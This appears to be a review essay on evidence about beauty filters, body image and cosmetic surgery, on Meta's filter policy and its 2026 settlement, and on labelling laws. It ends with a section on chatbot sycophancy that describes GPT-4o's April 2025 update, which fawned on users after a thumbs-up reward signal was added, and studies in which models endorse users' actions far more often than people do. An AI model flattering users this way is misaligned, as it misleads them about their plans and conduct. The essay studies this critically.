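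The subtraction removes only as much lasting anxiety as the first questionnaire captured. Suppose filters and anxiety have no effect on each other, and each woman's scores vary randomly around her usual level of each from one survey to the next. The usual levels account for half of the variation in each score and correlate with each other at 0.9, because women prone to worry score high on both. Anxiety scores from the two surveys then correlate at 0.5, and anxiety correlates with filter use at 0.45, whether in the same survey or six months apart. The formula gives (0.45 − 0.45 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.45²), or 0.28, in both directions.

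That is as large as the path Ma and colleagues found from anxiety to filter use, yet in this example it reflects no influence. A single anxiety score measures a woman's usual anxiety imperfectly. Knowing that she uses filters a lot improves the estimate, and that improvement appears in the model as an effect of filters.

Researchers want to know whether a woman who uses filters more than she usually does then becomes more anxious than she usually is. Two surveys aren't enough to tell. With two scores from each survey, there are ten variances and covariances, but a model that separates usual levels from temporary changes has 13 unknowns. A third survey would raise the totals to 21 variances and covariances and 20 unknowns, which is just enough.

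Ma and colleagues acknowledge the problem. As a check, they assumed values for the three missing quantities, and the paths in both directions stayed positive whether usual levels made up 25%, 40% or 55% of the variation. But they also assumed that the usual levels of anxiety and filter use correlate no more strongly than the raw scores, whose correlation is 0.46. If the temporary ups and downs are unrelated, the usual levels must correlate much more strongly than that to produce the raw correlation. The check therefore doesn't rule out the explanation in the example.

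The path from filter use to later anxiety is larger, at 0.45, and harder to explain in this way. Filter use in the first survey predicted later anxiety better than earlier anxiety did (0.57 against 0.47), although the best predictor of a score is normally the same score at an earlier date. Filters may make women more anxious over time, but earlier advice-seeking, like-seeking and fear of other people's judgement also predicted later anxiety better than earlier anxiety did. This suggests that the first anxiety score was a poor measure of the women's usual anxiety, in which case the model would exaggerate the effect of all three behaviours.

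The researchers also didn't measure depression, self-esteem or perfectionism, any of which could affect both anxiety and filter use. Their results are good evidence that appearance anxiety and filter use are correlated over several months, and give some reason to think that anxious women turn to filters, but they are weak evidence about how much either causes the other.

### Knowing that pictures are edited

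Ma and colleagues expected media literacy to protect women. They measured it with statements about knowing that most appearance pictures on social media are altered. Women who scored higher tended to be less anxious and to use filters less (correlations of −0.44 and −0.47 in the first survey).

The researchers also tested whether media literacy weakened a chain linking appearance anxiety to fear of other people's judgement, and that fear to more filter use later. The planned test, of the link between anxiety and fear, found no reliable protection, though the sample was small enough to miss a modest effect. Surprisingly, in an exploratory test of the link between fear and filter use, the indirect link from anxiety to filter use was 0.08 among women with high media literacy (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.16) and about zero (−0.01) among those with low media literacy.

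Ma and colleagues suggest that a woman who knows how much other people edit their pictures may think her own unedited face will look worse beside theirs. But they tested the same idea for three behaviours without correcting for multiple tests, and only filter use showed the pattern. The result needs to be replicated before anyone cites it as evidence against media-literacy lessons or labels on edited pictures.

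### What people want from a filter

Researchers who measure only how often people use filters count hiding a pimple, becoming unrecognisable and trying out purple hair as the same behaviour. Javornik, Marder and colleagues (2022), in *What lies behind the filter?*, interviewed ten people and surveyed 536 about why they used face filters on Instagram. They distinguished between presenting an ideal self, a true self and a transformed self (a different version of oneself). Soman and colleagues report that, in this study, ideal self-presentation went with lower self-acceptance (−0.27), while true and transformed self-presentation went with slightly higher self-acceptance (both about 0.15). A survey that combined the three could find almost no link between filter use and self-acceptance. The survey described earlier, which tied body dissatisfaction to beautifying filters but not to "goofy" ones,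 also suggests that the kind of use matters.

Some users who say they present their true selves with a filter may only want to correct bad lighting. Others may sincerely call a flattering picture true, since Epley and Whitchurch found that people tend to mistake a slightly beautified portrait for their real face. If so, people may only be better off when they don't notice a gap between the picture and themselves, and the result for "true" self-presentation doesn't show that accurate pictures are good for them.

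The direction of cause is just as unclear here, because people who accept their looks have less reason to post an ideal version of themselves. Ross has the same problem with a survey in which people who wanted to present an ideal self used beauty filters more for that purpose, and people who used filters this way had a less consistent sense of identity.

Interviews can reveal differences that are missed by asking only how often people use filters. Zhang, Hao and Li (2026) interviewed 45 Chinese filter users for *Mirror, Mirror, Am I Beautiful?*. Some retouched moderately and tried to look natural, while others avoided their original pictures and relied heavily on filters. A person who uses a light filter every day might therefore be at less risk than one who takes few selfies but can't bear to see one unedited. The 45 interviews can't establish how common either pattern is.

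### From a surgeon's anecdote to a popular diagnosis

Around 2018, cosmetic doctors began to describe patients who brought filtered selfies to the clinic and asked to look like the images. Writers usually credit the name "Snapchat dysmorphia" to Tijion Esho, a British cosmetic doctor. K. Ramphul and S. G. Mejias asked in the title of a 2018 article whether it was "a Real Issue".

*Chasing Digital Perfection in a Filtered World* (Frasier, Werpachowski and colleagues, 2026), a commentary for dermatologists, still uses "Snapchat dysmorphia" for patients who want to copy their filtered selfies. Other researchers use the term more broadly. *Filters and Fillers* (Maes and de Lenne, 2022) applies it to a link between filter use and favourable attitudes to cosmetic surgery. *The effects of social media and photo-editing applications on body image* (Bugeja, Spirou and Raman, 2026) uses it to describe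 a group of people, mostly women under 35, who are preoccupied with perceived flaws and use editing tools to deal with them. *The association between use of social media and the development of body dysmorphic disorder* (2024) cites research suggesting that Snapchat dysmorphia may lead to that disorder. The term now covers a request to a doctor, an opinion about surgery, a group of people and a possible cause of mental illness, so evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence of another.

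Snapchat dysmorphia isn't an official psychiatric diagnosis. Frasier and colleagues place the wider phenomenon of "social media dysmorphia" within the framework of body dysmorphic disorder, which psychiatrists described more than a century before Snapchat. A patient with that disorder might once have brought a magazine cover to the clinic. Filtered selfies may have changed what patients ask for without increasing the number of patients.

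The statistical evidence behind the term is weak. According to The Hawk's *Social media filters promote unrealistic beauty standards*, 72% of members of the American Academy of Facial Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery said in a 2020 survey that their patients wanted to look better in selfies. Because that is a percentage of surgeons, it doesn't show how many patients wanted this. Patients may also want to look better in selfies without wanting to match a filter. Frasier and colleagues cite a survey of 740 adolescents in which spending more than four hours a day on social media was associated with more dysmorphic concern, but that finding is about time online, not filter use.

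Doctors still have good reason to take these patients seriously. Frasier and colleagues report that 75% of patients with body dysmorphic disorder remain dissatisfied after cosmetic procedures and 16% say their symptoms get worse. They recommend screening patients who may have the disorder and referring them to mental health professionals, for example if they have suicidal thoughts or keep asking for more procedures. That advice is sensible whether or not a filter contributed to a patient's concerns.

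### Approving of surgery, considering it and having it

Research on filters and cosmetic surgery mostly measures attitudes. The usual questionnaire, the Acceptance of Cosmetic Surgery Scale, has 15 statements in three groups. They cover benefits to the person, such as feeling better about oneself; social motives, such as helping one's career or pleasing a partner; and whether the person would consider surgery. Someone can score fairly high by approving of other people's operations.

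Bugeja and colleagues surveyed 169 Australian women aged 18 to 35. Those who often edited their selfies were more accepting of cosmetic surgery than those who seldom or never did. After allowing for self-esteem, editing frequency accounted for about 14% of the remaining variation in acceptance. Frequent editors also feared other people's judgement of their looks more than women who never edited, but they weren't more dissatisfied with their looks once the researchers allowed for self-esteem. Low self-esteem may explain why women who edit more seem less satisfied. Adjusting for self-esteem may also have hidden a real link, since disliking one's looks can be part of low self-esteem.

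Maes and de Lenne analyzed the three parts of the cosmetic surgery scale separately in a survey of 333 Belgian adolescents. Those who used face filters more often were more open to surgery for social reasons and more likely to consider having it, but they weren't more convinced of its personal benefits. Body filter use was linked only to openness to surgery for social reasons, and only among girls. Most of the adolescents seldom used either kind of filter. On a scale from 1 (almost never) to 5 (almost always), average use was 1.9 for face filters and 1.4 for body filters. Almost two-thirds of the 1,152 adolescents contacted didn't complete the online survey, so those who did may not be typical.

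Maes and de Lenne offer one explanation that doesn't require unhappiness with one's appearance. People partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, so a girl who sees herself editing her nose every day may conclude that changing a nose is acceptable. The attitude could just as easily come first, since someone who already sees nothing wrong with altering a face will be more relaxed about both filters and surgery. In either case, approval of surgery isn't in itself evidence that filters have harmed anyone's self-image.

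Viewing other people's selfies may matter more than posting one's own. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Online selfie behavior and consideration of cosmetic surgery in teenage girls*, surveyed 762 Chinese girls with an average age of almost 17. Girls who viewed more selfies by others were more likely to consider surgery, partly because they compared their appearance more and were less satisfied with it. Posting selfies was not linked to considering surgery once the researchers controlled for viewing them. They didn't ask about filters, so their results don't distinguish girls who edited their selfies from girls who didn't.

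The largest of these surveys, *Social media exposure and its association with acceptance of cosmetic surgery* (Alharbi, Muaddi and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,206 women in the Jazan region of Saudi Arabia. Women who reported using photo-editing apps scored 5 points higher on acceptance, on a scale from 15 to 105. However, this item appears in the tables as "photo editing increases picture sharing", which is a different question from whether someone edits pictures. Women who followed beauty experts scored 12 points higher, and women aged 45 and over scored 12 points above those aged 18 to 23. Alharbi and colleagues say it is equally plausible that acceptance of surgery leads to social media use, because women who already accept surgery may seek out related content.

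Surveys that follow people over time provide some evidence about the order of events. *The Impact of Social Media on Health Behaviors, a Systematic Review* (2025) describes several in which people who engaged heavily with appearance content were later more interested in plastic surgery. These surveys concern what people look at, much of which may be pictures of other people.

None of these results shows that filters lead to operations. The Bugeja, Maes and Alharbi studies measured acceptance of cosmetic surgery, which includes considering it. Li and colleagues measured only consideration, and they excluded girls who had already had a cosmetic procedure. Money, fear of pain, parents and doctors can all keep someone who is considering surgery from having it. To connect filters with procedures, researchers would need to record people's filter use first and then check, preferably in medical records,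 who later had an operation.

### Children's AI-made images of themselves

Children may have less experience to draw on when judging an altered picture of themselves. *How beauty filters like TikTok's 'bold glamour' affect tweens using social media*, a University of South Wales description of research with tweens, includes a collage by a girl who drew two versions of herself. The "real-life" self had no filter, which "makes her sad", while the "filter self" was happy. One child's collage can't establish an effect, but it shows how a filter could please a child and then leave her disappointed when she turns it off.

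López López, Jiménez Arriaga and Miranda García (2026), in *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development*, surveyed 302 children aged 6 to 12 in Mexico City and Guadalajara. All of them used an app with AI image features, such as filters or avatar makers, at least once a week. Children with more exposure to such images were less satisfied with their bodies (r = −0.42). On a scale from 1 to 4, average satisfaction was 3.0 in the low-exposure group, 2.7 in the middle group and 2.1 in the high-exposure group.

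These differences are large, but the measures make them hard to interpret. The exposure scale measures how often children use the apps, but also how much they like the resulting image and identify with it. A child who dislikes her real face may especially like the altered one, and she would then score as highly exposed even if she seldom used the app. The self-image questionnaire also asks about identifying with digital versions of oneself, so the two scales overlap. López López and colleagues surveyed the children only once and didn't record total screen time, body mass index, puberty or family income, any of which could account for part of the link.

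The article's statistics also contain an error. The article reports an F value of 15.63 for the difference in satisfaction between the exposure groups, with exposure explaining 9% of the variation. The group sizes, averages and spreads in its table imply an F value of about 31, with exposure explaining about 17%. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, so either the table or the test must be wrong.

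Children whose parents supervised their use of these apps and talked with them about it were more satisfied with their bodies (r = 0.31). López López and colleagues conclude that parents can reduce the effect of the images. That conclusion requires evidence that the link between exposure and dissatisfaction is weaker in families where parents are more involved. They say they tested for this but report no result. Parents who talk with their children about apps may also help them feel good about themselves in other ways.

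### Boys and men

*How photo editing in social media shapes self-perceived attractiveness and self-esteem* (2023) notes that almost all studies of photo editing have included only women, although at least one found a link between editing and body dissatisfaction in both sexes. Maes and de Lenne included boys, but fewer than a hundred, so they could easily have missed a modest link in boys.

Questions about thinness and smooth skin may also miss what worries many boys. PsyPost's *Muscle dysmorphia linked to use of social media photo filters* describes a study by Kyle Ganson and colleagues of 912 Canadian adolescents and young adults. Participants who used photo filters more had more symptoms of muscle dysmorphia, a preoccupation with not being muscular enough, and boys and men scored higher on some of these symptoms. The researchers had also surveyed the group a year earlier, but this analysis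 used only the second survey, so it can't show whether the filter use or the symptoms came first.

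## Labels, bans and age limits for beautifying filters

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, suspended filters that imitate cosmetic surgery in 2019, when few people had run experiments on beauty filters. It later allowed them again, and in 2026 it agreed to keep them from anyone under 18 to settle a lawsuit. TikTok set its own age limit. Norway, France and Israel require labels on some retouched pictures.

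### Instagram suspends the filters, then allows them

The Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* quotes many internal Meta documents, including an early 2018 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, on using filters to get teenagers to open Instagram's camera every day. Meta's research had found that face filters were the main reason popular creators stayed on Snapchat, a rival app. One employee warned that beautifying filters would "undoubtedly perform well" in tests but that what people like in the short term may not be healthy for them.

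That October, Meta commissioned a Duke University psychologist who specialised in eating disorders and body image to review the research. The psychologist concluded that the risks of editing selfies and viewing manipulated photos "far outweigh the benefits". Meta put the filters on Instagram anyway. A year later, journalists and mental health experts criticised filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery, and in October 2019 the company suspended them.

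In November, staff proposed making the ban permanent. The ban would cover effects that beautified a face by changing its structure in ways makeup can't, but not effects that turned the user into a character or an animal. Andrew Bosworth, who ran Meta's augmented and virtual reality work, objected that users would just move to less restrained apps. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, wanted to keep the ban.

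Mark Zuckerberg made the decision on plastic surgery filters in spring 2020. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg opposed banning plastic surgery filters* (2023) describes a lawsuit by more than 30 states, which alleges that he cancelled a meeting on the subject and rejected the ban as "paternalistic". Rachel Lanier's *Written Testimony* to the US Senate (2026) quotes a May 2020 email in which he favoured "lifting restrictions but not promoting on IG".

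Under the new policy, outside creators could make most of these filters, but Instagram wouldn't make or recommend any. Instagram still banned a few effects, such as those that drew a surgeon's "nip and tuck" lines on the face. Meta said in 2023 that it banned filters that "directly promote" cosmetic surgery, changes in skin colour or extreme weight loss. This rule was much narrower than the one staff had proposed, because a filter can reshape someone's nose the way surgery would without promoting surgery.

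If a platform doesn't recommend a filter, fewer people come across it by chance. But this does little to stop people who go looking for one, and they may be the users most worried about their looks.

### Who the 18 experts were

On 18 February 2026, Zuckerberg defended the decision before a Los Angeles jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or K.G.M., had joined Instagram at nine. She said that Instagram and Google's YouTube had addicted her and worsened her mental health, and that beauty filters had contributed to her body dysmorphia. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, told the court that all 18 outside experts Meta had consulted about the filters had raised concerns, according to the Associated Press's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids' Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026).

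Other accounts describe the experts differently. *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* (Hinchliffe, 2026) calls them a panel that Meta convened. EPPC's opinion piece *Under oath, Meta’s Zuckerberg showed why Big Tech can’t police itself* calls them "internal" experts. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* mentions no panel but describes a study that Facebook commissioned from the University of Chicago.

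According to internal documents in the Tennessee case, Instagram's head of public policy told Bosworth in November 2019 that the company had engaged "with nearly 20 outside experts and academics". A later presentation described them as independent and from around the world. So they weren't Meta employees, although Meta chose whom to ask. The complaint doesn't name them. The Chicago study may have been a separate piece of work, as the Duke review was.

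Accounts of what the experts said also vary in strength. According to the presentation, they generally agreed that the filters "raise significant concerns related to mental health and wellbeing", especially for teenage girls. The head of public policy wrote that they were "nearly unanimous on the harm". Tennessee's lawyers went further and wrote that the experts "overwhelmingly found" devastating effects on young women. The presentation is probably the most reliable account, since the head of public policy was arguing for a ban and the lawyers were suing Meta.

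The concerns of 18 specialists are a good reason for caution, especially if some of them treat the patients most at risk. But the specialists all had the same small body of research to draw on, so their opinions aren't 18 separate pieces of evidence. An expert can also have serious concerns about a filter without knowing how often it does harm.

### The argument over proof

*Mark Zuckerberg and his Ray-Ban entourage have their day in court* (Feiner, 2026) reports Zuckerberg's argument that filters are a form of expression and that a company needs "quite clear evidence" of harm before restricting expression. He said that the staff who worried about wellbeing hadn't shown him any data he found compelling. In a deposition for a separate New Mexico case, quoted by Fortune (2026), he also dismissed the examples people had given him as anecdotal.

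He was largely right about the state of the evidence in 2020. The selfie experiment by Mills and colleagues had found no clear harm from retouching, and the slimming-filter experiment didn't appear until 2025. The Duke review reached a confident conclusion, but even it can't have drawn on many experiments with filters.

However, weak evidence of harm doesn't show that the filters are safe, as Meta's vice-president of product design argued in an email to Zuckerberg after the decision. "There won't be hard data to prove causal harm for many years, if ever," she wrote, and she had hoped for "a moderately protective stance" because of the risk to minors. She acknowledged that she was somewhat biased, as one of her two teenage daughters had been in hospital twice, partly for body dysmorphia.

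The two of them disagreed about what to do in the meantime. If Meta allowed harmful filters, some teenagers might become ill, which is worse than losing one way of altering a selfie because Meta banned a harmless filter. This favours caution for minors, even on weak evidence. The case is less clear for adults, who have a stronger claim to decide for themselves.

Meta also had an unusual chance to get better evidence. It had switched the filters off in October 2019 and was about to allow them again, so it could have restored them for a random half of adult users and asked both groups how they felt about their looks. That experiment would have been far larger than any in the published research.

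Zuckerberg's account of his motives is also disputed. He testified that the risk of losing users wasn't a big factor, since the filters weren't hugely popular. But the states alleged that he had cited a "clear demand" for them in 2020, according to Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does ‘very little’*.

OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that the jury found for Kaley, in one of two high-profile cases that Meta lost that spring. The verdict is weak evidence about filters, because her lawsuit also blamed infinite scrolling and autoplaying videos, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), while Meta blamed her difficult childhood. Even a verdict about filters alone would concern one person and couldn't show how filters affect most users.

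### The 2026 consent judgment

The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later they settled, and the judge signed a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. It covers 47 states, Washington, D.C., and several territories. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a ban on cosmetic procedure filters for users under 18, along with daily time limits, an overnight block and hidden like counts. Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. PPC Land (2026) reports that the company has six months to make the product changes, so the deadline falls in late February 2027.

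The digital rights group EFF (2026), short for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reproduces the definition. The term "Cosmetic Procedure Filter" covers augmented reality effects as well as ordinary filters, if they distort, reshape or idealise the user's face beyond what is possible without cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup. There are three exemptions:

- effects that turn the user into an animal or a non-human or fictional character, such as a puppy or an elf
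- effects that smooth skin or do what ordinary makeup can, provided they don't alter the appearance of the underlying facial structure or meaningfully change skin tone
- parody and exaggeration, such as extreme distortions that no surgeon would attempt

The definition closely resembles the rule that Meta's staff proposed in November 2019, except that the staff proposal wasn't limited to minors. The states also promised to send Meta a letter by late October 2026 with examples of effects that the definition covers and effects that it doesn't. These examples are needed because the wording leaves some common cases unclear.

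| Effect | Covered by the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed nose | Yes | It reshapes the face, which otherwise takes surgery |
| Smoothed skin | No | The makeup exemption allows it |
| Lightened skin tone | Unclear | A "meaningful" change loses the exemption, but ordinary foundation can lighten a face |
| Cartoon face | No | The character exemption allows it |
| Portrait from a text prompt | Probably not | The software doesn't alter the user's face |

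The ban clearly covers a nose-narrowing filter only if the filter moves the nose's outline. A filter can also make the nose look narrower by shading its sides, as makeup artists do. This shading changes the appearance of facial structure, so it doesn't qualify for the makeup exemption. But ordinary makeup can do the same thing, so the shading doesn't seem to meet the main definition either. It is probably allowed, because an effect outside the definition doesn't need an exemption.

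Skin lightening raises the same problem, with more at stake. The exemption's wording suggests that the states wanted to stop filters that meaningfully change skin tone, but a filter that makes a face two shades lighter may do no more than a pale foundation. A list of examples could resolve this by listing any obvious lightening of the whole face as banned.

The exemption for cartoon filters is sensible, but it is easier to abuse when the character is beautiful. A designer could take a filter that enlarges the eyes and slims the jaw, add pointed ears and call it an elf. The exemption depends on what the filter is for, so someone has to judge whether the filter's main appeal is the ears or the slimmer jaw.

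AI tools that redraw an uploaded selfie are harder to classify than portraits made from a text prompt. The definition covers "any digital filter" and depends on what happens to the face, regardless of what the user asked for. A tool that slimmed a girl's jaw when she had only requested a new background might fall under it. If so, Meta would have to check how its image models change faces when users haven't asked them to, and fixing the models could be easier than blocking individual effects.

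The definition also mentions only the face, so it doesn't cover a filter that slims the waist. The restriction doesn't stop teenagers from retouching a photo in another app and posting it on Instagram, or from looking at adults' filtered pictures. The survey by Li and colleagues suggests that viewing selfies may matter more than posting them.

The ban may also remove fewer filters than it would have in 2020. In January 2025, Meta closed Spark, the software that outside creators used to make filters, and removed their filters from Instagram. Meta's own filters remained, but the company had already said it wouldn't make ones that imitate cosmetic surgery.

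Some teenagers will also pass as adults. The judgment requires Meta to estimate users' ages and limits how often it may mistake a minor for an adult. If Meta uses commercially available methods, the limits after a year are 10% for users aged 16 and 17 and 3% for those aged 13 to 15. Up to 100 of every 1,000 users aged 16 and 17 could therefore keep the filters without trying to cheat.

### Are subtle edits safer?

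The makeup exemption is based on the assumption that smoothing skin is less harmful than reshaping a face. Larger changes do make the picture look less like the person.

But a subtle edit may invite more comparison because it looks attainable. A girl who uses a filter to add elf ears doesn't expect to see them in the mirror, but clear skin and brighter eyes look like her own face on a good day. The survey that linked body dissatisfaction to appearance-enhancing filters but not to "goofy" ones supports the exemptions for parody and most characters, but not the one for smoothing.

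The analogy with makeup is also imperfect. A woman wearing foundation sees the same skin in the mirror as in her photo until she washes it off, but a filter improves only the photo. The legal test is whether makeup could have produced the change, while the comparison effect depends on the gap between the photo and the face she sees in the mirror.

Experiments don't settle the question. In the digital mirror experiments, virtual makeup, which the judgment would normally allow, lowered some people's opinion of their looks. But those experiments didn't compare a smoothing filter with one that changes the shape of the face. Researchers could randomly assign adults to either filter or an unedited picture, then ask how they feel about their looks when they next see a mirror.

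Until someone does that, the exemption is easier to defend on practical grounds than on psychological ones. Phone cameras already smooth skin to reduce image noise, and on the present evidence it would be hard to justify forbidding teenagers to smooth their skin on a screen when they are allowed to wear concealer. But the exemption doesn't give parents evidence that smoothing filters are harmless.

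### Objections to the settlement

EFF objects more to the measures that accompany the filter ban than to the ban itself. To find the teenagers, Meta has to estimate the age of every Facebook and Instagram user in the states that settled, and EFF argues that this threatens everyone's privacy and anonymity. The judgment requires Meta to delete data collected only for age checks, but with exceptions and after a "reasonable" time that it doesn't define. It also sets no limit on how often Meta may mistake adults for minors, although those adults can appeal.

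EFF also said in a statement on the day of the settlement that young users would be less able to speak, find information, form communities and play. It would prefer that Meta give users of all ages tools to set their own limits. That makes sense for notifications, which many people want to silence, but it is less convincing for filters, because a teenager who can't bear to see her unedited face is unlikely to switch them off. The exemptions also allow most playful uses.

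EFF has a stronger argument about who decides which effects count as cosmetic procedure filters. The states will help Meta decide, and they can take the company to court. Meta therefore has a reason to remove doubtful effects, including harmless ones. A public list of examples would reduce the risk of losing harmless effects, because creators and users could see how the rule is applied and challenge it.

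Others doubt that the ban deals with the real problem. The think tank AEI describes filters and like counts as features that "ostensibly" harm some teenagers' sense of self-worth, and the evidence on filters partly supports that caution. By contrast, *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, argues that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and will keep designing its apps to hold young people's attention. Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) reports the view that many of the settlement's terms may reduce unhealthy comparisons but that regulation may still be necessary.

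The states mainly reply that the measures are enforceable and take effect within months. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general. This is not evidence that removing the filters will make teenagers happier with their looks. If the states asked Meta to measure that effect, the auditor's access to Meta's data could help researchers study it.

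### TikTok and Snapchat

Bosworth's objection from 2019, that users would move to other apps, still applies if only Meta has to act. But TikTok acted first, announcing in November 2024 that it would stop users under 18 from using some appearance effects, such as those that enlarge the eyes or plump the lips. It would still allow effects that are obviously jokes, such as animal ears. Press reports said teenagers would also lose skin smoothing, which would make TikTok's rule stricter than Meta's on that point. An age limit like this does little if a 14-year-old can give a false birthday and the company doesn't check.

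Snapchat has more to lose from such a rule. Its filters helped make it popular, and Meta saw them as the reason creators stayed. Its parent company, Snap, settled Kaley's case before trial, as TikTok did, and the Meta judgment doesn't bind either company. But about $5 billion of Meta's payments depends on its main competitors adopting similar measures, so the states have a strong financial reason to press Snap, TikTok and YouTube to do so. EFF counts this as another fault of the settlement. If the competitors do adopt them, teenagers will have fewer places to find the filters that Meta removes.

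### Laws that require labels

Several countries require advertisers to disclose retouching rather than banning it. Israel's law, in force since 2013, requires a notice covering at least 7% of any advertisement in which editing has made a model look thinner. Since October 2017, France has required the words "photographie retouchée" on commercial photos in which software has made a model's figure slimmer or fuller. Advertisers who omit the label risk a fine of €37,500, or up to 30% of the advertisement's cost if that is higher. In 2023, France passed a law extending the requirement to influencers' promotional posts, with a separate label for AI-generated faces and figures.

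Norway's law, in force since July 2022, covers more kinds of editing. Advertisers and influencers must put a standard label on any advertisement in which they have changed a person's body shape, size or skin. Meta may still offer a skin-smoothing filter to a 14-year-old, but a Norwegian influencer who uses one to advertise face cream must label the advertisement.

All three countries aim these rules at advertising. A woman who narrows her nose in a selfie and posts it for her friends doesn't have to label it unless someone is paying her to promote something. The laws therefore don't cover most of the filtered pictures people see of their friends and themselves.

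### Do labels help viewers?

Most experiments have found no benefit from labelling pictures of models as retouched, though labels should help if people feel worse because they believe the pictures are real. The meta-analysis *Labels to Prevent the Detrimental Effects of Media on Body Image* (Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers, 2020) pooled these experiments and found that labels didn't protect viewers' body image. Most of the research concerned young women looking at pictures of thin models, so it is weaker evidence about men, children or faces.

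One reason labels add little may be that viewers already know the images are edited. Few adults think a perfume advertisement shows a model's natural skin. Knowing about editing doesn't reliably stop people from comparing themselves with the people in the images, and media literacy gave no reliable protection in the panel study by Ma and colleagues.

A label can also draw unwanted attention to the altered body part. In *Directing Gaze*, Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2014) tracked women's eyes as they looked at fashion advertisements. The women looked more at the altered body part when a label named it. A notice that a model's thighs were digitally slimmed could make a reader think about thighs, including her own.

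Showing people an unedited picture has had better results than telling them about editing. Some social media users post "Instagram vs reality" pairs, with an idealised photo beside a more ordinary one of the same person. Tiggemann and Anderberg (2020), in *Social Media Is Not Real*, randomly assigned 305 women aged 18 to 30 to see the pairs, only the idealised photos or only the ordinary ones. Women who saw the pairs or only the ordinary photos were less dissatisfied with their bodies afterwards than women who saw only the idealised photos.

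Women who saw only the real pictures also benefited, even though they had no idealised pictures to compare them with. The pairs may therefore have helped by showing an ordinary body rather than by revealing how someone faked an ideal one. If so, a platform could help users more by showing them more unedited pictures than by labelling edited ones. However, the experiment measured how the women felt right after a short viewing, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts.

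These studies mostly concern pictures of other people, and the results may not carry over to a user's own face. Someone who turns on a beauty filter already knows the picture is altered, so she would learn nothing new from a label reading "edited". She would learn more from a detailed label, such as "nose narrowed by 15%", but it might do harm by showing her which part of her face the software had treated as a flaw.

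A label could be more useful when the user doesn't know about the change. A phone camera may retouch selfies by default, or an AI headshot tool may lighten someone's skin when asked only to add a suit. People are poor at noticing mild improvements to their own faces. A label would guard against the inflation effect but not the comparison effect, so a setting that leaves the face unchanged would probably help more.

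## How chatbots come to praise their users, and the effect on users' self-ratings

The inflation effect is the main worry with chatbots because users may take the praise as an honest opinion. Someone whose plan a chatbot calls brilliant has no neutral assessment to compare with the praise, whereas someone using a beauty filter can switch it off and see their own face.

### Agreement in the training data

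Chatbots can learn to please people from the choices of human raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined pairs of answers from which people had picked the better one. They used a language model to label how the answers in each pair differed, then worked out which differences predicted the picks. Agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors. Naveed and Fain cite this research in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) as evidence that raters can prefer agreeable answers even when they are no more truthful.

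The analysis by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that the preference for validation is small in newer data, though tuning can amplify it. Users who rate replies to their own prompts may be more biased than hired raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it fawned on them. LaMontagne recalls in *AI Sycophancy* that if someone asked about a risky business idea, for example, it found a way to tell them they were right. By 29 April OpenAI had withdrawn the update for free users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would do the same for paying users later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

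OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on sycophancy*, says the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

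An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a plain reply scores 0.4 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but 0.6 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the total score, the plain reply scores 0.2 points higher overall. If it makes up only half, the flattering reply scores 0.1 points higher. Under the tuning formula given earlier, with β at 0.2 and a model that starts out flattering half the time, the share of flattering replies would be 27% with the first weighting and 62% with the second.

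Before the launch, OpenAI also tried the new model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. This was a poor safeguard against flattery, because the test measured the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers found the model slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the good results from users.

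In its early assessment, OpenAI said that changes to memory and fresher data may have contributed along with the thumbs signal, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Users complained about the model even though users had rated it highly. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one reply, and a compliment that pleases someone the first time can seem suspicious once every idea gets one. To fix this, OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to offer users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

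### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues measured what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than a factual claim. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters the user while contradicting what they said.

The researchers gave 11 models three sets of prompts and had another language model judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

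| Prompts | Endorsement by models | Endorsement by people |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | about 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature | 47% | not compared |

The headline result in the version that *Science* published in March 2026 is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". That wording understates the gap for general advice. The Decoder reports that humans endorsed users 39% of the time and that the models scored 38 to 55 percentage points higher, so the average difference of 48 is also in percentage points. This puts the models' average at 87%, more than twice the human rate.

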